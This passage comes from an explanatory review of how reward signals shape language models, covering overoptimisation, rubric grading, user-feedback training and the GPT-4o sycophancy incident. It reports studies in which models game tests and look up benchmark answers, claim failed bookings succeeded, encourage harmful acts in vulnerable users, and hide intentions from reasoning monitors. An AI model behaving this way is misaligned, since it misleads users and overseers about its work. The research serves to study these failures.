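Counting how often raters prefer agreement can therefore give the wrong prediction. Imagine ten equally common pairs. In nine of them, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, which adds 9 × 0.41 to the total. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so bad that only 1% prefer it, which subtracts 4.6. The total is negative, so the average reward favours correction.

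Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user had suggested something false. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are then more likely to share the misconception.

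A reward model may favour a user's wrong answer even on a question it would otherwise get right. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models only on questions that each had answered correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. An older model had the highest rate, but one of the four newer models still favoured the wrong answer 58% of the time.

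The same study found that reward models penalise answers that express uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them by an average of 22.6%. The older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove this bias, sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's activations that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. This reduced the length and hedging biases with little effect on general accuracy. The method did not work for sycophancy, because any reduction in agreement with users who were wrong also made the model worse in another way, such as by reducing agreement with users who were right.

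Correcting one bias in the reward can make another behaviour worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth et al., 2026), adding a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened the model's answers, as intended, but also made them more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### AI judgements against written principles

A language model can replace the human raters, using a written document as its criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the full text of Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. Each model ranked the candidate answers by repeatedly picking the one that best fitted the principles from those remaining.

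This is cheaper than hiring people, and developers can revise the principles without collecting new human ratings. But a document that includes both helpfulness and caution as goals rarely specifies how much of one to give up for the other, so the judge's own tendencies determine the balance. Those tendencies can even override the text. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the rankings by Gemma 3 12B rewarded it, while those by Qwen3 14B were close to neutral and those by GPT-OSS 20B penalised it.

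### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a good answer into separate criteria, usually written for one particular prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is typically the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics also have negative weights for things to avoid.

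One weakness of rubric-based rewards is the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had three frontier models check whether the model's answers met the criteria it had newly earned credit for. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both graders made similar kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

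A better grader cannot fix a rubric that omits important criteria. After medical training with the strong grader, three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they worked without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also much wordier and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or on whether the answer left something out. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. They present this imbalance as a likely explanation for the results, but did not test it by changing the rubrics.

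*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points to a problem with adding up rubric points. As an invented example, suppose a rubric for a feverish baby gives 5 points for saying clearly when to seek urgent care and 1 point for each of ten minor pieces of advice. An answer with all the minor advice but no mention of urgent care scores 10, beating one that covers urgent care and four minor pieces of advice, which scores 9. The paper reports a model that behaved in much this way. Told "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

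On the medical test, rubric training raised the model's score on the usual criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria withheld from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Cutting answers by 42% left that score unchanged, so length alone did not explain the fall. The damage also depended on the subject, as judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue.

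The researchers had found the incentive without training anything. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward under the usual sum and two alternatives. In one, a group of related criteria earned credit only if the answer met all of them. The other, ProRubric, also withheld a group's credit if the answer did something specified as unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care.

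| Edit to the answer | Usual sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the usual sum, a model could omit the most important advice, name one extra item and still get a much higher score. ProRubric grouped the same criteria without rewording them and raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, recovering about a third of the loss from the original model's 54.1. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests another defence, randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step so that the model cannot rely on a fixed template.

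### A worked example of weighting

Any developer who combines signals faces a similar trade-off. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a weak short story, and the developer scores answers on a main signal for accuracy and usefulness and on a second signal for user approval. With invented figures, a candid answer scores 0.80 on the main signal and 0.55 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.50 and 0.90. If approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has the remaining $1 - w$, the totals are

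$$\text{candid} = 0.80 - 0.25w \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.50 + 0.40w$$

| Weight on approval | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once $w$ exceeds 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46. In general, the threshold is $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the candid answer's lead on the main signal and $b$ is the flattering answer's lead on approval.

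Now suppose that on a second story the main signal separates the two replies less clearly, scoring the candid one 0.70 and the flattering one 0.60, with approval unchanged. The threshold drops to 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22. The same weight of 0.3 would then reward candour on the first story and flattery on the second. Testing a weight only on cases where the main signal works well can therefore give false reassurance. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update to placing too much weight on short-term feedback.

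A signal's influence also depends on its scale. If the developer measured approval from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 and kept the same weight, approval would have ten times the influence. A published weight therefore means little unless readers also know how widely each signal's scores vary.

### Changing the weights in a readable reward

Gaebler and colleagues wanted a reward whose weights people could see and change. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution into 329 rubric items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them, mainly those that varied enough in their experiments. Each of the three models scored candidate answers on these items, and the researchers fitted weights that best predicted the rankings the same model had made using the constitution. They discovered that Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy when an item that should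 have had a negative weight got a positive one.

Praise is not sycophantic if the work deserves it, so the grader had to score sycophancy by comparing two answers. It removed the user's opinion from the prompt, got a new answer from the model, and checked how much the model's verdict changed.

The researchers then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each training prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those answers. Gaebler and colleagues report these effects:

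- A larger penalty on sycophancy narrowed the gap between the ratings a model gave the same text when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for arguments.
- More weight on conservative arguments and less on liberal ones moved all three models' answers to the right, including on political topics left out of training.
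- More weight on helpfulness made models more helpful, but also more willing to assist with harmful requests.

Changing the weight on one reward mostly did not affect the behavior targeted by the others. Political weights had little effect on harmfulness, though rewarding helpfulness made some models' answers more liberal, especially Gemma's. The researchers trained only one model for each setting, so small differences may be noise.

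They also tested the effect of biased preference labels. The model recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person with a male or female name. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels that went against gender stereotypes. As that share rose, models trained with ordinary learned reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, and the bias spread to film recommendations. Models trained with the rubric reward barely changed.

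The rubric reward resisted the bias because its discrimination item recorded only whether a person's gender changed the answer, not which gender benefited, so no weight on that item could produce a preference for stereotypes. The same restriction would stop the rubric reward from learning a good preference that its items could not capture. The comparison was not quite even, since the learned reward models trained on 400 biased pairs, while the rubric reward used 200 alongside unbiased data from the other experiments.

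### Readable rewards and learned ones

A readable reward lets a developer find and fix a bad incentive before training, as with Gemma's sycophancy. A learned reward model can pick up qualities that nobody thought to list, but it also picks up the raters' biases.

Researchers can identify some of what a learned reward favours. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to extract the main features that raters favour from preference data without guessing them in advance. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) starts from the reward and a series of training checkpoints. A language model proposes plain-language objectives that might explain how answers changed during training. The method keeps the objective that best accounts for the reward not yet explained, then repeats. The resulting weighted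 lists captured more than 90% of the behaviour of popular open reward models. In one case, they showed that training was making a model more permissive about discussing illegal acts. The lists could still miss a rare but serious incentive.

The case for readable rewards is strongest for behaviours that developers can already name and measure, such as sycophancy, and weaker for overall quality. Gaebler and colleagues chose from fixed sets of candidate answers, so their models could not find new answers that exploited the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models that could, and rubric scores rose while judges without the rubric preferred the original answers. Developers who use rubrics therefore need a measure of quality that does not come from the rubric.

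## Deciding how hard to optimise a reward that only approximates the goal

Rubrics, reward models and automatic tests all contain errors, and the damage they do depends on how hard a developer optimises the score. A little optimisation usually helps even when the reward is flawed. With more optimisation, the score keeps rising, but the quality it is meant to measure levels off and may then fall. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

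### Why a high score selects for errors

The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the grader overrates it, and the top answer among many usually does so partly for each reason. Picking the best of 1,000 rather than the best of 10 selects more strongly for quality, but also for overrating.

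Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the score is true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed. An answer's expected lead in quality is then its lead in score multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better on average. More selection still improves the answers, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

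Random error of this kind therefore can't explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the reward model's limited training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra words stop helping. Optimisation then pushes the model towards overlong answers.

The same thing happens outside language models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. In one, a system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success.

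### The 2022 formula and what came after it

Measuring this decline with human raters would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and used the large one to measure the true reward. For best-of-n sampling, the improvement over the starting model followed

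$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. The KL divergence for best-of-n is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so each $n$ has its own $d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, chosen here for illustration, the formula gives:

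| Distance $d$ | Answers to choose from | Improvement in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The improvement peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. A developer who generates 150 times as many answers as at the peak loses a quarter of that improvement and does no better than with six answers.

The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted their results up to $n = 60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method can't simply be reused for another.

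Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve that describes it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from comparisons, when GPT-4's judgments were used in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

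Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of $K$ and $\ln(pM)$ is smaller sets the limit. Once $K$ is the larger of the two, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation.

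Because of the logarithm, adding data helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises $\ln M$ from 6.4 to 12.6. If $p$ is 1, this supports only about twice the KL divergence and 40% more gain.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range of data, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. For their smallest proxy model, the peak true reward closely tracked $\sqrt{\ln M}$ ($R^2$ = 0.992), but $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly (0.571). The results therefore support sharply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact curve. As in the 2022 work, no human judged the answers. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a model by reinforcement learning, so the rule can guide how a KL limit should grow but can't supply the limit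 for a particular run.

### Which reward errors matter

These formulas treat a reward model's errors as one quantity. Shang and colleagues instead sort them by what they do to training:

| Error | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer outscores the best one | Harmful | Training can end up favouring the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful | Training can stall on it before finding a rarer, better answer |
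| A wrong score is below the starting model's average | Usually harmless | Training makes the answer less likely anyway |
| An answer that the model almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless for a while | It has little influence on the updates |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can help | Training moves to better answers sooner |

The guarantee for rare answers weakens as training continues. The proof treats an answer's wrong score as negligible only if the answer is rare enough, and that threshold falls exponentially as the run gets longer. A developer who doubles the length of a run therefore can't assume that errors that were harmless in the first half will stay harmless in the second.

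This classification helps explain why a reward model's accuracy (how often it ranks the preferred answer first) poorly predicts how well training will go. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, including the harmless ones. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with the improvement in true reward. They also tried a version of accuracy that does not penalise wrong rankings when the rejected answers score below the language model's average. This version usually predicted the improvement better than standard accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

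A reward model's error on an answer matters only if the model being trained writes that answer, so the same reward model can work well for one starting model and badly for another. A short trial run with the model to be trained is likely to be more informative than a leaderboard of reward models. The theory covers a much simplified learner with a single prompt and exact updates, but the experiments with real models generally agree with it.

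Researchers at OpenAI accidentally over-optimised an early GPT model against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Whatever prompt they gave it, the model steered the text to a wedding party. The transitions mostly made sense, but at least once the model ended its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. The reward model probably measured sentiment poorly and was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Because it didn't measure whether the text suited the prompt, the same ending scored best for every prompt.

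### How models exploit automatic checks

A model can pass a test suite without doing the work. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded cheating. On new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated 3% of the time before this training and 38% afterwards. The researchers had first taught some copies of the model a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation, and these copies also learned to cheat.

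Developers also create such environments by accident. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the model ahead of much larger ones at the top of the leaderboard. SWE-bench Pro consists of real software bugs that people have since fixed, and the model had found the fixes in the project history that came with each task. When Poolside removed the fixes, the model looked for the answers online.

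Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit of the same benchmark by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The drop is much smaller than the share of retrieved answers, which suggests that Opus 4.8 could have solved most of those tasks anyway and looked up the answer because it was available. Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

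Removing the answers from an environment doesn't necessarily stop models from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 unpublished tasks in a sealed environment with no answers to find. Nearly all of the eight models in the main comparison searched for them anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui concludes that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the study did not examine how any of them had been trained.

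Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately, made no such attempts. Most lookups in Cursor's audit were on the open web, which Gui's environment blocked, and the model also received different instructions in the two studies. Jain notes that hacking increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A cheating rate measured in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

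A model with no answer to copy can still fit its program too closely to the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was larger on longer tasks, and among the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just memorised the test inputs.

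Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong, because an agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap. This may also be why stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, while Cursor found more cheating in newer models. A more skilled model is probably better at building a working database, which shrinks the gap, and also better at finding a published fix, which is a way to cheat.

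Even an instruction to ignore the tests may not work. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five fairly small models 148 hard programming problems. The models solved 15.5% to 24.4% of the problems at the first attempt without the tests, and 37.2% to 54.7% when the prompt included all the tests. The second range includes runs in which the prompt forbade using the tests. In the runs that allowed their use, some of the gain could be legitimate, since tests also clarify vague requests.

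The checks themselves can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A developer who trains on tasks like these may penalise correct work as well as reward shortcuts.

### Whether exploiting graders leads to other misbehaviour

Training a model to cheat on tests might teach it only to cheat, or it might cause emergent misalignment. In 2025 Taylor and colleagues released *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of short tasks whose prompts reveal a weakness in the grading. In one task, the model is asked to write a thank-you note and told that the score depends on counting words such as "grateful". Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, list the collection among the kinds of training data that have produced emergent misalignment.

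Jose and Stastny tested whether the same thing happens when a model learns to cheat through reinforcement learning rather than from such examples. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hinted in the prompt at ways to get round them. In some runs the model learned to cheat, and by the end of those runs it did so almost every time. As the cheating increased, the model also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one in which it could get a larger role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. In runs where the model never learned to cheat, its behaviour in those scenarios did not get worse.

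The result does not seem universal. An appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, gave no misaligned answers on the main test but showed some misaligned behaviour elsewhere. Cheating may not spread much to other tasks either. The training that raised gpt-oss-20b's cheating on coding problems from 3% to 38% raised it only slightly on *School of Reward Hacks*, where the model already cheated often.

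How a model interprets its cheating may matter as much as the cheating itself. Jose and Stastny used inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. Their ordinary training prompt had pointed out the exploits without approving them, so a model that finds an exploit by itself might generalise differently.

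### Limits on optimisation and their costs

In the reinforcement learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did not increase the true reward at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the model converge sooner, much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, and the penalty can have other benefits, such as preventing the personality shift that Vennemeyer and colleagues saw in fine-tuning. However, it discourages good changes as much as bad ones. A low KL divergence also doesn't prove that a model is safe, since a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour considerably.

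Stopping early saves computing, but the developer can't tell when to stop from the reward, because it is still rising when quality begins to fall. People, or a grader that played no part in training, have to rate answers from successive checkpoints. Stopping a little too soon usually loses little of the possible improvement. In the worked example above, choosing among 25 answers instead of 147 still gives 94% of the maximum improvement.

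Developers can also score each answer with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score. This reduces what an answer gains by exploiting a quirk in one model, but the developer has to train and run them all. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies of such ensembles, and the title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues, says that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Averaging does not remove errors that the reward models share. The penalty on hedged answers that Fein and colleagues measured is a likely example.

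Refreshing the reward model deals with the decline more directly. The developer pauses training, collects new comparisons between the model's current answers, and trains a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the true reward. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 4$, a single round of reinforcement learning gives a true reward of 2.6 and four rounds give 4.0. The estimate is an extrapolation they did not test, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first. Refreshing also does not remove the random error that makes scores overstate quality from the start. Its main drawback is the human labour it requires. In their setup, a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance, so every round would need at least that many.

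With automatic tests, the equivalent of refreshing is to keep closing loopholes, and Poolside's experience suggests that this work never ends. Blocking the code-hosting site GitHub helped, but some tasks needed it to install software, and looking things up online is part of a programmer's job. Telling the model not to copy solutions reduced the cheating but didn't end it. Poolside is building language-model judges that read the record of each attempt, but these catch only the kinds of cheating their designers already know about. Using such a judge in the reward is also risky. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions from it.

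## Using user ratings, A/B tests and engagement figures

A chatbot's customers constantly supply scores by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, continuing or abandoning a conversation, and returning the next day or not. These figures cost almost nothing to collect, and most companies would track them anyway.

A metric such as the thumbs-up rate can shape a model in two ways. Developers can use it as a reward in training, usually by building a reward model that predicts which answers will get a thumbs-up. They can also use it to decide which version to release, by running an A/B test that gives different versions to different users and compares the results.

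Clicks on single messages work well as a reward because each click can be credited to one message. Whether someone is still a customer next month depends on many answers and is hard to credit to any one of them, but an A/B test can use it because it compares whole versions of a model. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a behaviour over thousands of updates, whereas an A/B test chooses among a handful of finished models and can only favour behaviour that training has already produced. Repeated A/B tests can have a similar effect to reinforcement learning if each winner becomes the starting point for the next version. A developer that removes user ratings from the reward may therefore still slowly train for them if it uses them to choose releases.

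### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented case, OpenAI used its customers' feedback first as a reward and then as a reason to release an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in a year. For each update, the company tests many small changes separately and then combines them. The update in this case combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

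One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As in the earlier weighting example, giving approval a larger share of the total reward can make a model more flattering. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

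OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the new version. Offline tests, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI released the version on the strength of the offline and A/B results, despite the testers' concerns.

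The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

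OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and explain known limitations when it announces an update. Its list of changes does not include removing thumbs-up clicks from the reward or giving them less weight.

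In its account, OpenAI doesn't give the weights from before or after the change, explain what the primary signal measured, or report figures from the A/B test. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs-up reward. Such an experiment would be needed to show how much that reward mattered.

### What employees told reporters

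*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed its candidate models to a handful and tested them on users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI mentions only that users liked the model.

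The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, whereas OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts.

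Teams at OpenAI later examined how they had made HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That supports the company's public explanation, but the thumbs-up reward can't explain all of GPT-4o's flattery. GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to, came before the update that added this reward, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, included GG when he complained that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

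### Training on real users' reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a similar experiment and published the weight they gave each reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They used the heart reactions that people leave on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages, and trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. Then they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the weights on helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 and varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

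| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and scored worse on safety. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes exploited this. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye in reply to every message.

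Han and colleagues say the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness. The gain is also small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128.

Hearts were chosen partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. If that share is per message, the A/B test raised it by only 0.028 percentage points. At the same rate, this would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%, even if giving hearts caused people to stay.

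The models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas critics had found HH too inclined to prolong conversations. Flattery may raise several metrics, but a metric that rewards warm goodbyes can favour the opposite behaviour from one that rewards long conversations.

### What a model can learn from vulnerable users

Meta's experiment produced a more cheerful and somewhat less useful chatbot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a worse possibility, in which some users reward answers that harm them. Testing this on real people would be costly and ethically doubtful, so they used language models to play the users and rate the answers. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on the answers with especially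 good or bad ratings.

In one setting, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist for users who said they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and it learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

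The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model received background information describing these users as gullible or overdependent on it. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the background information no longer described anyone as gullible. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so 2% would have been 10 million people.

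The obvious defences worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data to the training, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the failure and started talking people out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

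Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. An average over ordinary prompts can easily miss behaviour that depends on who is asking.

Williams and colleagues set up the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiments show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and are now old.

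### How often models side with users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, gives some evidence about real people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceitful or illegal acts. On average, the models sided with the user on 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the statements.

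The headline result was that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and Stanford University (2026) used similar wording in its summary. The 49% is a gap in percentage points. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that on the advice requests, humans endorsed the person's action 39.1% of the time, while the models averaged 87.4% and ranged from 77.2% to 94.3%. The models' average is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. A rate 49% higher than the human one would be only about 58%. For the Reddit posts, a percentage increase can't be calculated, because the researchers chose posts on which the human figure was zero.

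These rates also leave out the answers that took no clear side, which were most of them. Across all the advice requests counted in the preprint, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and humans 12%. The models openly disapproved 3% of the time and humans 19%. So the models differed from humans more in how rarely they told people they were wrong than in how often they approved. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so newer models may do better.

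### Whether people prefer the flattering model

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

In the live chats, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 for making amends. Participants trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but the reply influenced them just as much.

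People also rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chats they said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. A developer who trained on these ratings, or released whichever version scored best on them, would get a more sycophantic model.

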